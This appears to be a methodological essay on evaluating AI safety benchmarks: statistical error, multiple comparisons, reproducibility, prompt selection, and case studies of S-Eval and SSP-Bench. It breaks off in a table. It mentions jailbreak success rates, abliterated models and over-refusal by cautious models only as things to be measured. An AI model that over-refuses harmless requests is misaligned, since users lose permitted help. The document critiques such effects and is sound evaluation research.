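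Setting the temperature to zero makes answers nearly repeatable, but Miller advises against it if the only aim is to reduce noise. In a simple case with one-word answers, a prompt that produces a harmful answer 30% of the time would appear perfectly safe at temperature zero. Temperature zero also changes what is measured, since chat products normally sample their answers. Beyer and colleagues report that most jailbreak research nevertheless takes the most probable word at every step.

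How much rerunning a benchmark helps depends on the claim being made. NIST's *New Report* (2026), from the US standards agency, distinguishes a model's accuracy on a benchmark's own questions from its accuracy on the wider population of similar questions. The difference between two models may be statistically significant on the first measure but not on the second. The claim that model A is safer than model B is usually about the second, so its confidence interval must account for the choice of prompts.

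Treating related prompts, such as near-duplicates or translations of one request, as independent can also make the estimated standard error too small. Miller found that the correct standard error was 1.9 times that estimate for a set of mathematics problems translated into several languages, and three times for a reading test with many questions per passage. Resampling whole groups of related prompts corrects for this. *How I Aligned Your Model* (2026), a study of multilingual safety training, gives attack success rates with 95% intervals from 2,000 such resamples.

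According to *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026), earlier work found the standard errors from typical evaluation pipelines to be 40% to 60% too small. An interval labelled 95% would contain the true value only about 57% to 76% of the time. The paper's method includes a useful check that compares two samples from the same model. If the procedure often finds a significant difference between them, its error bars are too narrow.

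### Related models and many comparisons

Some claims compare groups of models, for example that open-weight models are less safe than closed ones. For these claims, the models are also a sample, and models from the same family resemble each other. *How Sensitive Are LLM Leaderboard Claims to Hidden Model Selection?* (2026) estimated the correlation between related models on public leaderboards at 0.44 to 0.65 for a base model and its instruction-trained version, and about 0.78 for successive versions. At 0.78, 20 models in five families of four carry about as much information as six unrelated models. Resampling whole families with replacement, as Desai and colleagues did, accounts for this correlation. Small sets of models can mislead even when the models are unrelated. Wang and colleagues found a strong correlation that vanished after they added models.

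Leaderboards create another problem because they compare many pairs of models at once. Twenty models make 190 pairs, and if all 20 were equally safe, about nine or ten pairs would still differ significantly at the 5% level. Holm's correction limits these false positives by sorting the p-values from smallest to largest and testing them in order. With 36 comparisons, the smallest must be below 0.05/36, the next below 0.05/35, and so on. Once one fails, neither it nor any larger p-value counts as significant.

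Chandrahas (2026), in *evalci*, a software library for such tests, applied this correction to nine models' published MMLU scores. Three of the eight gaps between neighbours in the ranking were not significant, even with 14,042 questions. Without the correction, all three would have passed the 5% threshold, with p-values of roughly 0.02 to 0.03. The analysis used only total scores, so a paired test might find some of these gaps significant. One of the six correlations between benchmarks in Li and colleagues' agent-safety comparison suggested that models more vulnerable to planted instructions broke fewer rules under pressure. Its p-value was 0.016, but a simple correction for six tests requires a p-value below 0.0083.

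### Metrics that share only a name

These calculations assume that both scores use the same metric, but metrics with the same name can have different definitions. Solanke recorded metrics' definitions as well as their names in the AISafetyBenchExplorer catalogue. The NESSiE benchmark's "safe score" measures whether a model withholds forbidden information. CASTLE's "safety score" gives equal weight to several aspects of personalised safety, and MedSafetyBench's is a weighted score for medical safety. Some attack success rates count every successful jailbreak, some count each strategy once, and others grade severity or measure how much a defence helped.

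Solanke gives these as examples and has not counted how often such clashes occur. He proposes that every benchmark publish a standard entry for each metric, giving the metric's exact meaning, judge, aggregation method and differences from the usual definition.

### Code that runs only after changes

Two teams using the same benchmark can also end up running different software if they have to modify its code to make it run. *Benchmark of Benchmarks* (Chu, Shen and colleagues, 2026) studied 31 safety benchmarks on jailbreaks, prompt injection and hallucination, published between November 2022 and November 2024. Two researchers independently spent up to four hours trying to run each one, and the study kept the better result. They got 68% to run, but only 39% of all 31, including those that released no code, ran without modification. Among the roughly 24 that had code to run, about half worked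 unmodified.

The problems usually came from mismatched software versions and file paths that existed only on the original author's computer. Six repositories were affected because OpenAI had changed the library that programs use to call its models. One researcher rewrote the affected calls following OpenAI's guide, while the other wrote code that made the old calls work. Both versions ran, but Chu and colleagues did not measure whether the scores differed. Fixes like these could therefore make scores less comparable, but the size of the effect is unknown.

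Such details can change scores on benchmarks of cybersecurity knowledge. Berriche, Shalby and colleagues (2026) audited eight of these benchmarks with ten models in *Benchmark Scores Are Pipeline-Dependent*. On one task, the scoring code ignored answers it couldn't read. Gemma 4 gave readable answers to only two of 1,000 questions, both correct, and scored 100%. Its score would be 0.2% if unreadable answers counted as wrong. On another benchmark, GPT-5.4 scored 0.3% because the code set a limit of five output tokens and the provider rejected limits below 16. It scored 81.4% when the limit was raised to 16.

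When Berriche and colleagues ran all eight benchmarks under common settings, nine of the ten models moved at least three places in the ranking on at least one of them. They don't claim that their settings are the only correct ones. Safety tests involve the same choices of settings, and technical failures can also inflate their scores. If a program counts an empty reply or an error message as a refusal, a broken connection produces a perfect safety score.

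The documentation often doesn't reveal these choices. Berriche and colleagues examined nine settings for each benchmark, such as the prompt template and the treatment of invalid answers, and could not reproduce 44 of the 72 settings from the documentation alone. They recommend storing the models' raw answers so that others can apply a different scoring rule without running the models again. For safety benchmarks, however, sharing these answers can spread harmful text. Chu and colleagues found 940 successful jailbreak answers posted openly beside one well-known benchmark, with no warning. Testers could publish the label for every prompt, which is enough for a paired test, and share the answers only with researchers who need to judge them again.

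## Is a benchmark better if models score lower and further apart on it?

Designers often defend a new safety benchmark by showing that models score lower and further apart on it than on older ones. They reason that an easy test hides differences in safety, and that a harder test with a wider range of scores reveals more of them. In 2026, *AIR-Bench Live* still lists harder prompts and a wide spread of scores among its main results. This is a good argument that a test can tell models apart, but a weaker argument that the differences it measures are differences in safety.

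### The case for S-Eval

Yuan, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *S-EVAL*, make the argument in full. The team, from Zhejiang University and the Chinese company Alibaba, trained a language model to write 20,000 plain harmful requests in Chinese and English, plus ten jailbreak versions of each. They compared a sample of 1,000 plain English requests with four older sets: AdvBench, the red-teaming prompts in HH-RLHF (Anthropic's Helpful and Harmless data), and two Chinese collections, Flames and SafetyPrompts, in machine translation. (This SafetyPrompts is a test set, not the review of the same name.) One judge, which the team had trained itself, scored the answers of 17 models in English:

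| Benchmark | Average safety score | Reported range (points) | Kendall's tau with S-Eval |
|---|---|---|---|
| AdvBench | 93.6% | 7.53 | 0.60 |
| SafetyPrompts | 90.6% | 14.12 | 0.44 |
| HH-RLHF | 84.5% | 20.72 | 0.80 |
| Flames | 79.1% | 22.36 | 0.65 |
| S-Eval | 61.6% | 50.36 | |

Yuan and colleagues cite the lower scores, wider range and more even distribution as evidence that S-Eval "more effectively reflects the safety of LLMs".

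The label "95% confidence intervals" is misleading because the ranges measure how far apart the models' scores are, not how uncertain each score is. Dropping outliers from the published scores and taking the distance between the 2.5th and 97.5th percentiles reproduces the ranges exactly.

Dropping outliers shrinks AdvBench's range from 36.9 points, with all 17 models included, to 7.53. The outliers are Mistral 7B (49.6%) and Yi 34B (82.9%), the two models that AdvBench separates most clearly from the rest. These two also rank last on S-Eval, but they stay in its range because its other scores are spread out enough that neither counts as an outlier.

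### Where the argument holds

A harder benchmark can rank models that a saturated one can't. In the item response model that Desai and colleagues used, let θ be a model's safety and b a prompt's difficulty. Two models with θ = 3 and θ = 4 score 98.2% and 99.3% on prompts with b = −1, but 37.8% and 62.2% on prompts with b = 3.5. The harder prompts keep the models in the same order but widen the gap from about 1 point to 24, which a few hundred prompts are enough to detect.

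S-Eval's lower and more spread-out scores do help it distinguish models. The 17 models make 136 pairs. In tests at the 5% level that treat prompts as independent and don't correct for the number of pairs, AdvBench separates 93 pairs and S-Eval 122. S-Eval has nearly twice as many prompts, but it would still separate about 113 pairs if it had only 520, as AdvBench does. Its real advantage is probably larger, because many of AdvBench's prompts are near-duplicates. The gain is mostly among models that score above 97% on AdvBench.

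### The pairs that change places

Spreading scores further apart doesn't by itself make a benchmark's ranking more accurate. AdvBench and S-Eval put 107 of the 136 pairs of models in the same order and 26 in opposite orders, and AdvBench ties the other three, so Kendall's tau is (107 − 26)/136, or 0.60. Between HH-RLHF and S-Eval, tau is 0.80. S-Eval mostly keeps the older benchmarks' order and widens the gaps between scores, so the claim that it reflects safety better depends on whether it is right about the pairs it reorders.

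Few of those reversals are clear. In 18 of the 26, the gap on AdvBench is small enough for chance to explain, so S-Eval doesn't really contradict it. In three more, the same is true of the gap on S-Eval. Five pairs remain in which both benchmarks show a significant difference, in opposite directions. The last column shows how often S-Eval's ten kinds of jailbreak succeeded on average, so there a lower figure is safer:

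| Pair | AdvBench score | S-Eval score, plain requests | S-Eval attack success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o / ChatGLM3 6B | 98.9 / 94.0 | 52.0 / 57.7 | 33.2 / 53.2 |
| GPT-4o / Gemma 7B | 98.9 / 91.5 | 52.0 / 61.8 | 33.2 / 43.8 |
| LLaMA 3 70B / Gemma 7B | 95.6 / 91.5 | 54.7 / 61.8 | 27.6 / 43.8 |
| Vicuna 13B / Gemma 7B | 98.9 / 91.5 | 57.1 / 61.8 | 53.2 / 43.8 |
| Qwen 14B / Baichuan2 13B | 99.8 / 98.3 | 73.5 / 77.4 | 47.6 / 52.4 |

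In four of the five pairs, S-Eval's jailbreak results agree with AdvBench and not with S-Eval's own plain requests, so S-Eval alone can't settle which benchmark is right. Its plain requests and jailbreaks rank the 17 models with a tau of only 0.38, which is lower than the agreement between its plain requests and AdvBench. The jailbreak results don't show that AdvBench is right, because resisting jailbreaks is a different property from refusing plain requests.

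We need evidence from outside both benchmarks to decide which is right about GPT-4o and Gemma. One source is a set of models whose difference in safety is known in advance. *When No Benchmark Exists* compares ordinary models with "abliterated" versions, which have been modified to remove their tendency to refuse. For two of three model sizes, its measure of bizarre behaviour told the ordinary and abliterated versions apart no better than guessing, even though the scores varied mainly with the model under test, which looks like good separation. Its measure of concerning behaviour separated the two versions almost perfectly, though with only ten cases per group.

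### Other causes of low, scattered scores

A harsh judge lowers every model's score. If it wrongly flags the same share of each model's safe answers, it also narrows the gaps between models, so harshness alone doesn't spread scores out. A judge can widen the gaps if its error rate differs between models. In an example from Chouldechova and colleagues, such a judge puts two equally safe models 14 points apart. The wording of the judge's instructions also affects scores. In Zhang's experiment, changing it moved one model's harmful rate by 24.2 points.

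The judge can't fully explain why S-Eval's scores differ from those on the other four benchmarks, since the same judge scored all five. But Yuan and colleagues compared the judge with human labels only on answers from Qwen 7B, where its balanced accuracy in English was 88%. They also found that its safety scores for 12 models correlated at 0.92 with those from another judge, LLaMA Guard 2. That makes large errors that vary between models less likely, but the two judges could make the same mistakes on the same models.

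Ambiguous prompts have a similar effect, because careful models can reasonably disagree about them. One of S-Eval's examples asks how people can use economic means to threaten others. The answer lists threats of dismissal, cutting off supplies and commercial espionage, and the judge labels it unsafe. A blackmailer might ask this, but so might someone writing a workplace policy, and most adults already know everything in the answer. If a benchmark has many such prompts, cautious models score higher than helpful ones. LLaMA 3 scored below LLaMA 2 on S-Eval, and GPT-4o below GPT-4 Turbo. S-Eval has no harmless prompts for comparison, so we can't tell from these scores whether the newer models are less safe or just less prone to over-refusal.

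Differences in capability also spread scores apart. Yuan and colleagues read ChatGLM3 6B's answers and found that it got the highest safety score of ten models in Korean because it often produced irrelevant or repetitive text. Shaik and colleagues found the same problem on a larger scale. On HarmBench, GPT-4o labeled 55% of the answers from 16 small models ambiguous, which counts as half safe. Statistical models that used features such as an answer's length and fluency could predict this label for six language models not in their training data, with a balanced accuracy of 0.80 on AIR-Bench and 0.83 on HarmBench. Part of the gap between two small models' scores therefore depends on how well they write.

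### Choosing prompts because models disagree on them

Designers can also produce a wide range of scores directly, by selecting prompts that separate the models. S-Eval does this only mildly, dropping a prompt if the judge is, on average, at least 95% confident that a group of test models answered it safely. In a trial with prompts about crime, 82.8% of the generated prompts passed both this filter and one for near-duplicates. Even if every model had answered all the discarded prompts safely, the average score before filtering would have been about 69% instead of 63%, so the filter explains little of the drop from AdvBench.

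Selection does much more of the work for Zhu, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *Automated Safety Benchmarking*, which concerns models that read both images and text. Their system gives each candidate prompt a separability score,

C = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p),

where p is the share of a group of models that answer it harmfully. A prompt that half the models fail scores 1, and one that a tenth of them fail scores 0.47. The system combines this score with the average harmfulness of the answers and the variety of the prompts, and keeps the best 4,000 prompts.

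The paper then cites the result as evidence of quality. The safest and least safe models are 70.0 points apart, compared with 54.3 on SafeBench and 46.4 on MLLMGuard, two existing benchmarks. Without the selection step, the gap is 40.4 points, smaller than on either. So the new prompts separate models better only after the system selects the ones that do, and nobody had filtered the older benchmarks in the same way. When Zhu and colleagues replaced the worst half of MLLMGuard's prompts with selected ones, its gap also grew, to 56.7 points.

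Selecting for disagreement magnifies existing differences between models, which may or may not be about safety. Suppose five of the ten models on a panel come from one family that mishandles requests written as poems. A poem that only this family fails splits the panel evenly (p = 0.5) and gets the top score, while a request that exposes a serious flaw in a single other model gets 0.47. The finished benchmark would be full of poems, and the family would look very unsafe.

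Selecting questions can spread models' scores much further apart while barely changing their ranking. In a study of capability benchmarks, Qian and colleagues kept 35% of the questions in 15 benchmarks, choosing them by quality measures that included separation. The best model's average rose from 69.1% to 92.3% and the weakest model's fell from 28.5% to 15.2%, so the range almost doubled, from 41 points to 77. The new ranking had a Kendall's tau of 0.93 with the old one. This is an excellent result for saving computation, but the wider range adds almost no information about which model is better.

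Selecting questions only for difficulty can distort how a benchmark ranks models. In *Adversarially Constructed Evaluation Sets Are More Challenging, but May Not Be Fair*, Phang, Chen and colleagues (2021) used each of 18 models to filter the easy questions out of four language-understanding tests. On MNLI, which asks whether one sentence follows from another, most models scored 80% to 90% on the full set. After filtering with the strongest model, none scored above 45%, and guessing gives about 33%. The scores were lower but also closer together, and the order changed with the choice of filtering model. Models built on the same base as the filtering model did especially badly. Human annotators had also disagreed on a disproportionate number of the remaining questions. Filtering harmful prompts the same way would probably favour the ambiguous ones.

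Designers can check for this bias. *JMedEthicBench* (2026), a Japanese test of medical safety, keeps only questions that at least two of five model families refused, then compares those families with others not used for filtering. The filtering families scored higher on average. *JMedEthicBench* attributes the difference to the strong safety training of the Claude and GPT models rather than to the filter, but a comparison between different families can't fully separate the two explanations.

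Even without deliberate selection, a few prompts may produce most of a benchmark's spread in scores. *Efficient Safety Benchmarking via Item Response Theory* (2026) estimated how sharply each prompt in AIR-Bench 2024 and SafetyBench separates models, and found that most do so weakly and a few strongly. People can read those few prompts and judge whether they test safety or something else.

### Difficulty, separability and novelty

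Later work has turned the informal argument into criteria that a program can optimise. Li, Kaiyom and colleagues (2024), in *AutoBencher*, describe a system in which one language model proposes topics, writes questions about them, and uses another model's mistakes to choose harder topics. For tests of knowledge and mathematics, the system looks for important topics that score well on three measures. If v is the list of the models' accuracies on the new dataset,

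difficulty = 1 − max(v),

separability = mean of |v − mean(v)|,

novelty = 1 − rank correlation between v and v̂,

where v̂ is the best prediction of v by linear regression from the models' accuracies on older datasets. On history questions, AutoBencher raised difficulty from 0.10 to 0.44 and novelty from 0.05 to 0.39 compared with existing tests, but separability only from 0.031 to 0.042.

These definitions are clearer than S-Eval's range, and they show a smaller advantage for S-Eval over AdvBench. Separability, which drops no outliers, is 13.0 points for S-Eval and 6.7 for AdvBench across the 17 models. This is about a twofold difference, while the reported ranges differ nearly sevenfold.

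Novelty comes closest to measuring whether a new benchmark reveals something old ones miss, because it is higher when the new benchmark ranks models in a different order. But a test that assigned scores at random would also be highly novel. Novelty also depends on how many models are tested. With as many older datasets as models, the regression can usually fit any set of scores exactly, so novelty falls to zero whatever the new test measures.

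Qian and colleagues instead reward agreement with existing benchmarks. One of their criteria is a benchmark's average Kendall's tau with others in the same field, and they regard a value above 0.7 as high. Rewarding agreement makes sense if the older tests are sound, while rewarding disagreement makes sense if outside evidence supports the new ranking. Neither condition can be checked from the coefficients alone.

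Another of Qian and colleagues' criteria does use outside information. It penalises questions that a larger model gets wrong and a smaller one in the same family gets right. They found that benchmarks seldom did well on both this criterion and separation. The criterion would not transfer easily to safety, because larger models are not reliably safer. On S-Eval, for example, LLaMA 2 13B scored 85.1% and the 70B version scored 77.2%.

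For safety prompts, Li, Kaiyom and colleagues dropped all three measures. Their system instead searches for prompts on harmful topics with the highest average attack success rate. It reached 0.38, compared with 0.28 for HarmBench and 0.08 for XSTest. Since they define a safe response as a refusal, the search favours any prompt that models tend to answer, including borderline ones. One example asks which psychological triggers a cryptocurrency scam used, supposedly for research on consumer behaviour. The "unsafe" answer lists scarcity, social proof, urgency, fear of missing out and authority, which marketing textbooks cover. Human annotators labelled 98.4% of the prompts harmful, so most of them probably belong in the test, but this check didn't measure how much harm the answers could do.

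*SSP-Bench* (2026) gives separability the most weight when it selects prompts, but it also states that validity, discrimination and stability are "non-substitutable".

### How often designers justify validity

Most benchmark papers offer less evidence than is needed to settle this debate. Bean and colleagues reviewed 445 articles that introduced benchmarks at leading machine-learning and language-processing conferences between 2018 and 2024. Only 53.4% presented evidence that the benchmark measures what it is meant to measure, and that count includes articles that merely suggested their design captured users' intentions better. About a third (35.2%) compared the benchmark with others for similar purposes, and only 16.0% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results.

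These figures cover benchmarks of all kinds, only 8.1% of which concerned alignment. The review left out benchmarks that companies released without a conference paper. When two reviewers coded the same 46 articles, their agreement was moderate (0.52, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect), so small differences between the percentages mean little, but the 16.0% is low enough that the reviewers' disagreement hardly matters.

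Bean and colleagues recommend that designers read the models' failures and check whether they come from the property the benchmark is meant to measure. For S-Eval, designers could collect the requests that GPT-4o answered and Gemma 7B refused, and ask people who don't know which model wrote the answers whether they could help someone do harm. If most of the answers could, S-Eval's ranking of Gemma above GPT-4o was right. If most couldn't, like the list of economic threats, Gemma was only stricter.

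## How should a new benchmark be compared with older ones?

To show that older benchmarks missed something, designers of a new safety benchmark usually run models on its prompts and compare the ranking with a published one. If the rankings differ, the new prompts may have exposed a real weakness, but the difference could also come from a different judge, an unusual set of models, or benchmarks that measure different things. *SSP-Bench*, from September 2026, is a good case to study because its published scores are enough for outsiders to redo the comparison.

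### Decide in advance what should agree

The comparison should start with a written definition of what the new benchmark is meant to measure, and "safety" is too broad a definition. Li and colleagues describe agent-safety benchmarks by six design choices: where the pressure to misbehave comes from, how realistic the environment is, which tools the agent has, how scoring works, whether it covers single actions or whole outcomes and patterns, and whether useful work counts too. AgentHarm and AgentDojo differ on five of the six, so nobody should expect them to rank models alike. AgentDojo and InjecAgent differ on two, which makes them a fair pair to compare. The scheme can't be used to predict how much two benchmarks will disagree.

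The designers then choose several older benchmarks that measure the same construct and a few that measure different ones, such as a capability test and an over-refusal test. Comparing against a single older benchmark is unreliable because, as Desai and colleagues point out, few benchmarks have been validated, and the older one may be flawed. Their relabelling test avoids this problem by using a group of benchmarks.

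Fixing the metric and the expected result before seeing any scores also helps, because the choice of metric can change the conclusion. Wang and colleagues compared R-Judge with a test of whether models blackmail or leak documents in fictional scenarios. Across the same 18 models, the correlation was +0.41 using R-Judge's specificity, +0.19 using balanced accuracy and −0.46 using recall, the share of unsafe records caught. Choosing the metric afterwards would have made it possible to report either a positive or a negative relationship. Wang and colleagues wrote down their hypotheses before each stage, but they call the whole analysis exploratory because their notes have no independent timestamps and later stages depended on earlier results.

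### Rerun the old tests, and use both judges

Published scores for the old benchmark may come from different settings, which can make them unsuitable for comparison with a new one. When Desai and colleagues checked their rankings against HELM's, the average correlation was 0.74 on ten benchmarks but only 0.25 on the four that depended on answer format, probably because HELM's prompts included worked examples and theirs did not. The check was small, but it suggests that the same benchmark can rank models differently when the settings change.

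Every model should complete every benchmark, or the paper should show how much the missing scores could change the results. In Wang and colleagues' study, two models could not complete AgentHarm. The adjusted correlation between AgentHarm and a jailbreak test was 0.72, but it ranged from 0.46 to 0.78 when the researchers tried every possible pair of scores for those two models.

A new benchmark often comes with a new judge, so a change in scores could come from the prompts or the judge. Storing all the answers and having both judges label them gives four scores per model, one for each pairing of prompt set and judge. If a model's score is lower on the new prompts whichever judge is used, the prompts caused the drop. If its score falls on both prompt sets when the judge changes, the judge caused it. Sometimes a judge is lenient only about a kind of harm that the new prompts contain, and then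 only human labels can show which judge is right.

### Compare the rankings with the right yardsticks

The usual summary is Kendall's tau between the old and new benchmarks' rankings of models, with a confidence interval from resampling whole model families. Readers need two reference points to interpret tau.

The rank agreement (tau) between a new benchmark and an old one is easier to interpret alongside the agreement between the new benchmark and a regenerated edition of itself. If the two editions agree at 0.75, a tau of 0.70 with the old benchmark is about as high as can be expected. If they agree at 0.95, variation between editions doesn't fully explain the 0.70. When a benchmark gives models similar scores, small differences in score can also cause large changes in rank. *Reliability without Validity* (2026) tested 21 models as judges. One benchmark put them all within 13.5 points and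 another spread them over 60.4, and Llama 3.3 70B ranked 5th on one and 19th on the other. The paper attributes such shifts partly to the difference in spread and partly to the benchmarks measuring different things.

The other reference point is general capability, since two benchmarks may agree only because both follow it. If *r* is their correlation with each other, and *a* and *b* are their correlations with capability, the correlation that remains after allowing for capability is

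(r − ab) / √((1 − a²)(1 − b²)).

If two safety benchmarks correlate at 0.60 with each other and at 0.70 with capability, the correlation between them falls to 0.22 after controlling for capability. Wang and colleagues use a version of this method for ranks. They remove from each benchmark's ranking the part that the capability ranking predicts, then correlate what remains.

### Take the averages apart

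An older benchmark's overall score is often an average of several tests, and a new benchmark may agree with only some of them. The ranking of models can also depend on how the tests are weighted. *aiXamine* (Deniz, Boshmaf and colleagues, 2026) tested more than 120 models on nine groups of tests covering safety, security and privacy, then reranked the top 15 using six sets of weights, each meant for a different use, such as healthcare or writing code. The average tau between the six rankings was 0.46, and four different models came first in at least one. A new benchmark could agree well with one of these rankings and badly with another, so its designers should report agreement with each component test as well as with the total.

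### What can make two benchmarks disagree

| Possible cause | Check | Result that points to this cause |
|---|---|---|
| Different prompts | Score both sets with one judge, then compare prompts on the same topics | The gap appears under either judge |
| Familiar old prompts | Write new prompts that match the old ones in topic and difficulty; test whether models can complete the old ones from memory | Models do worse on the matched prompts |
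| Different judge | Have both judges label all answers, and have people label a sample of those on which the judges differ | The gap changes when only the judge changes |
| Different construct | Correlate the new benchmark with each older test separately | It agrees with some tests and not with others |
| Noise | Rerun the old and new tests; resample prompts and model families | Reruns disagree as much as the two benchmarks do |
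| Real weakness | Read the answers, and test for the same weakness with prompts from another source | The gap survives the other checks |

Finding one cause of disagreement between benchmarks doesn't rule out others. *LLMEval-Fair* (2025), a study of general knowledge tests, illustrates this for familiar prompts. Its rankings from a private question bank correlated at about 0.65 to 0.72 with those from two public benchmarks, AGIEval and C-Eval. To test for contamination, the researchers blanked out parts of 1,000 questions and gave models three attempts to fill the gaps. Models succeeded far more often on the public questions than on the private ones, so both public tests had leaked. But C-Eval reversed the private bank's order for 27% of model pairs, and AGIEval for only 13%. Leaks alone don't explain why C-Eval disagreed twice as often.

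### How SSP-Bench makes and selects its prompts

*SSP-Bench* (safety, security and privacy) generates tests of four kinds of behaviour: refusing harmful requests, answering harmless ones, avoiding false statements and protecting private data. For the safety test, a language model writes harmful requests from collections of older attack prompts and from reports in AIAAIC, a public repository of AI incidents. Automatic checks remove prompts that are off topic, poorly written or wrongly labelled. The final safety test has 1,768 prompts chosen from 4,656 candidates. It includes 830 prompts that come directly from the source material and 938 altered versions.

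The designers use three separate groups of models. Three small models, with 2 to 3 billion parameters each, answer the prompts during generation, and the program uses their results to set whether the next batch should be harder. A larger group from the Qwen 2.5, Llama 3 and Gemma 2 families answers all the candidate prompts, and its results determine which ones stay. Another 24 models, including GPT-5, Gemini 3 and Llama 3.3 70B, take the finished test, and the published rankings are based on their results.

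This separation avoids the circularity of choosing and testing prompts on the same models. It isn't complete, since Qwen 3.5 and Gemma 4 in the final group are successors of models that helped to choose the prompts. But regenerating the safety test with three leading models instead of the three small ones gave a ranking with a tau of 0.93 with the original, almost exactly the same as regenerating the safety test with the small models again.

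For a candidate prompt, let *p* be the share of models in the selection group that respond acceptably. Then

difficulty = 1 − p,

separability = p(1 − p).

The program scores each prompt on difficulty, separability, distance from the prompts already chosen and distance from the old benchmark's prompts, then adds up the scores, with the most weight on separability. Separability, like the score that Zhu and colleagues use, is highest when half the models pass the prompt. The program picks the prompt with the highest total and repeats, skipping near-copies.

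Selecting the prompts adds little to the spread between models' scores. When the researchers drew safety prompts at random from the same candidates, 85% of pairs of test models still differed by more than one point, compared with 94% for the selected prompts. Most of the spread therefore comes from how the program writes the prompts and how the judge scores the answers.

### A quality score that validity doesn't enter

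SSP-Bench rates each finished test by how well it separates models and how stable its ranking is across three runs of the whole process:

separation = share of model pairs whose scores differ by more than 1 point,

stability = (1 + average τ between runs) / 2,

Q = 2 × stability × separation / (stability + separation).

For safety, separation is 0.942 and stability is 0.966, so Q, their harmonic mean, is 0.954. The designers chose the harmonic mean so that failing on either property would push Q towards zero, but failing on stability doesn't. If runs ranked models in unrelated orders, the average tau would be zero and stability would be 0.5, so with the same separation Q would still be about 0.65. Using tau itself as the stability score would fix this.

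The one-point threshold is also lenient, because with 1,768 prompts the standard error of the gap between two models that each score 70% is about 1.5 points if their results are independent. Raising the threshold to three points lowers separation to 0.83. The paper gives no interval for Q, and such measures can be imprecise. Qian and colleagues obtained a 95% interval from 0.54 to 1.19 for a similar measure of separation on a short mathematics test.

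No term in Q concerns validity. *SSP-Bench* treats validity as established by building its prompts from outside sources and checking them automatically. That is reasonable for the test of false statements, where a Wikipedia passage contains the answer, but the claim is weaker for safety. An incident report can show that a harm is real, but not whether a model should refuse a particular request inspired by it.

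### What people checked

Two people labelled 200 randomly chosen safety prompts as safe, unsafe or borderline. They gave the same label to 187 of them (93.5%), with a kappa of 0.85. Most disagreements were between "borderline" and "unsafe", and agreement rises to 97.5% if both labels are taken to mean that a model should refuse. The same two people also labelled 200 prompts from the over-refusal test, and both called 198 of them harmless.

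A kappa of 0.85 with 93.5% agreement implies that chance alone would produce about 57% agreement. If the two people used each label at similar rates, at least a quarter of the prompts must have received a label other than the most common one. Many of those were probably borderline, which the designers define as prompts where analysis is fine but practical help is not. One published example asks how a lobbyist in a fictional scenario might use emotional appeals and misinformation against an opponent. A flat refusal and a general discussion could both be acceptable answers, so the score depends heavily on which answers the judge accepts.

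The human check covered the prompts but not the models' answers or the judge's labels. It shows that two people mostly agree about which requests are harmful, which is necessary for a valid test, but it doesn't show whether a model with a lower score gives more harmful help.

### Choosing the old benchmark

The designers considered four existing collections of tests. They rejected DecodingTrust and TrustLLM because neither covered models released after 2024. HELM Safety and aiXamine had 14 models in common and ranked them similarly, with correlations of 0.72 to 0.84 on the four behaviours. The designers chose aiXamine because it covered all four behaviours and included newer models.

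Three of the four people behind aiXamine also wrote *SSP-Bench*, which gave them detailed scores to work with but makes the baseline less independent. aiXamine's agreement with HELM shows that it is a typical static ranking, which is enough for this comparison, but not that either ranking is right.

The comparison used aiXamine's published scores rather than new runs of its tests. Deniz and colleagues last tested the commercial models in November and December, and the SSP-Bench runs took place the following March and April. Both papers warn that providers can change a model without notice. A more important difference is that the old and new tests used different judges.

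### The result: almost no agreement with the old average

On the new safety test, scores run from 51.7% for Llama 3.3 70B to 99.4% for GPT-OSS 120B, a range of 47.7 points. The range on aiXamine's safety average is 14.1. The two rankings are unrelated, with a tau of −0.016 and a 95% interval from −0.39 to 0.36. (The figure covers 20 of the 24 models; including the four Gemma 3 models makes it about −0.10.)

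*SSP-Bench* attributes this to construct mixing, which means averaging tests that measure different things into one score. Seven of aiXamine's nine safety tests check whether a model refuses harmful requests. The other two use a content-moderation service, either OpenAI's moderation tool or Google's Perspective API, to check the model's output for toxic or harmful language. The new test agrees to some degree with all seven refusal tests and disagrees slightly with both moderation tests. Without the moderation tests, tau rises to 0.670, with an interval from 0.48 to 0.84.

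The new test's advantage in spread is much larger than its designers claim when it is compared only with the older tests that measure the same thing, the refusal tests. The 20 models' average scores on the refusal tests span only about 5 points, and in aiXamine's tables all 20 score 100% on Simple Safety Tests. Most of the 14-point range on the older tests came from the two moderation tests.

### Did the split come before the data?

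The paper doesn't say whether its authors divided the nine tests before or after seeing the correlations. There are 36 ways to drop two tests out of nine, and dropping the two that agree least with a new benchmark will usually raise the agreement of the rest. The paper also treats a similar case differently. In the over-refusal test, the older XSTest correlates with the new prompts at −0.16 but stays in the average, which still agrees well with the new benchmark (0.65).

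The tests could have been split this way from their descriptions alone, because refusing a request and producing text without toxic language are different things. Fixing the two groups now and repeating the comparison on models that neither paper has tested would settle the matter.

### One family of models causes most of the effect

The per-test scores in *aiXamine* allow a further check, which is to see which models produce the disagreement. Five of the 20 are versions of Qwen 3.5. All five score 98% or more on the new safety test and on average at least 99% on the seven refusal tests, but only 29% to 48% on the two moderation tests. Apart from Grok 4.1, every other model scores above 86% on both. These are the taus with the new safety ranking:

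| Models | Average of all nine tests | Seven refusal tests | Two moderation tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 20, as published | −0.02 | 0.67 | −0.12 |
| The 15 without Qwen 3.5 | 0.42 | 0.56 | 0.28 |

(The lower row comes from recalculating with aiXamine's scores, which give −0.04, 0.66 and −0.12 for all 20.)

Among the other 15 models, the moderation tests no longer correlate negatively with the new test, and the full average correlates moderately with it. The refusal tests still correlate more strongly, as expected if the full average mixes different constructs, but the difference is small for a sample of 15 models. The near-zero correlation therefore depends on five closely related models.

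The paper's explanation for their low moderation scores doesn't work either. It says models that refuse a lot score low because they leave the moderation tools little text to assess. But a short refusal contains nothing to flag, so it should score high. Claude 3.5 Haiku and GPT-OSS 120B refuse as much as Qwen 3.5 on the new test, yet they score between 92% and 98% on the moderation tests.

Another part of *SSP-Bench* suggests a simpler cause. In its privacy test, Qwen 3.5's replies include a visible "thinking" passage that repeats the private data even when the final answer withholds it. If the same thing happened in the moderation tests, the tools would have flagged harmful language that the model quoted while deciding what to do. This is a guess, but testers could check it by removing those passages and rescoring the replies. If the scores recovered, the disagreement would come from a fault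 in how testers processed the replies. Reporting the two kinds of test separately would still be good practice.

### The repeat on HELM

The designers repeated the analysis with HELM Safety to show that construct mixing is a general problem. They used ten models that they say both benchmarks cover. HELM Safety combines BBQ, a bias benchmark, with four tests that the paper counts as refusal tests.

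| Older score | Tau with the new safety test, 10 models |
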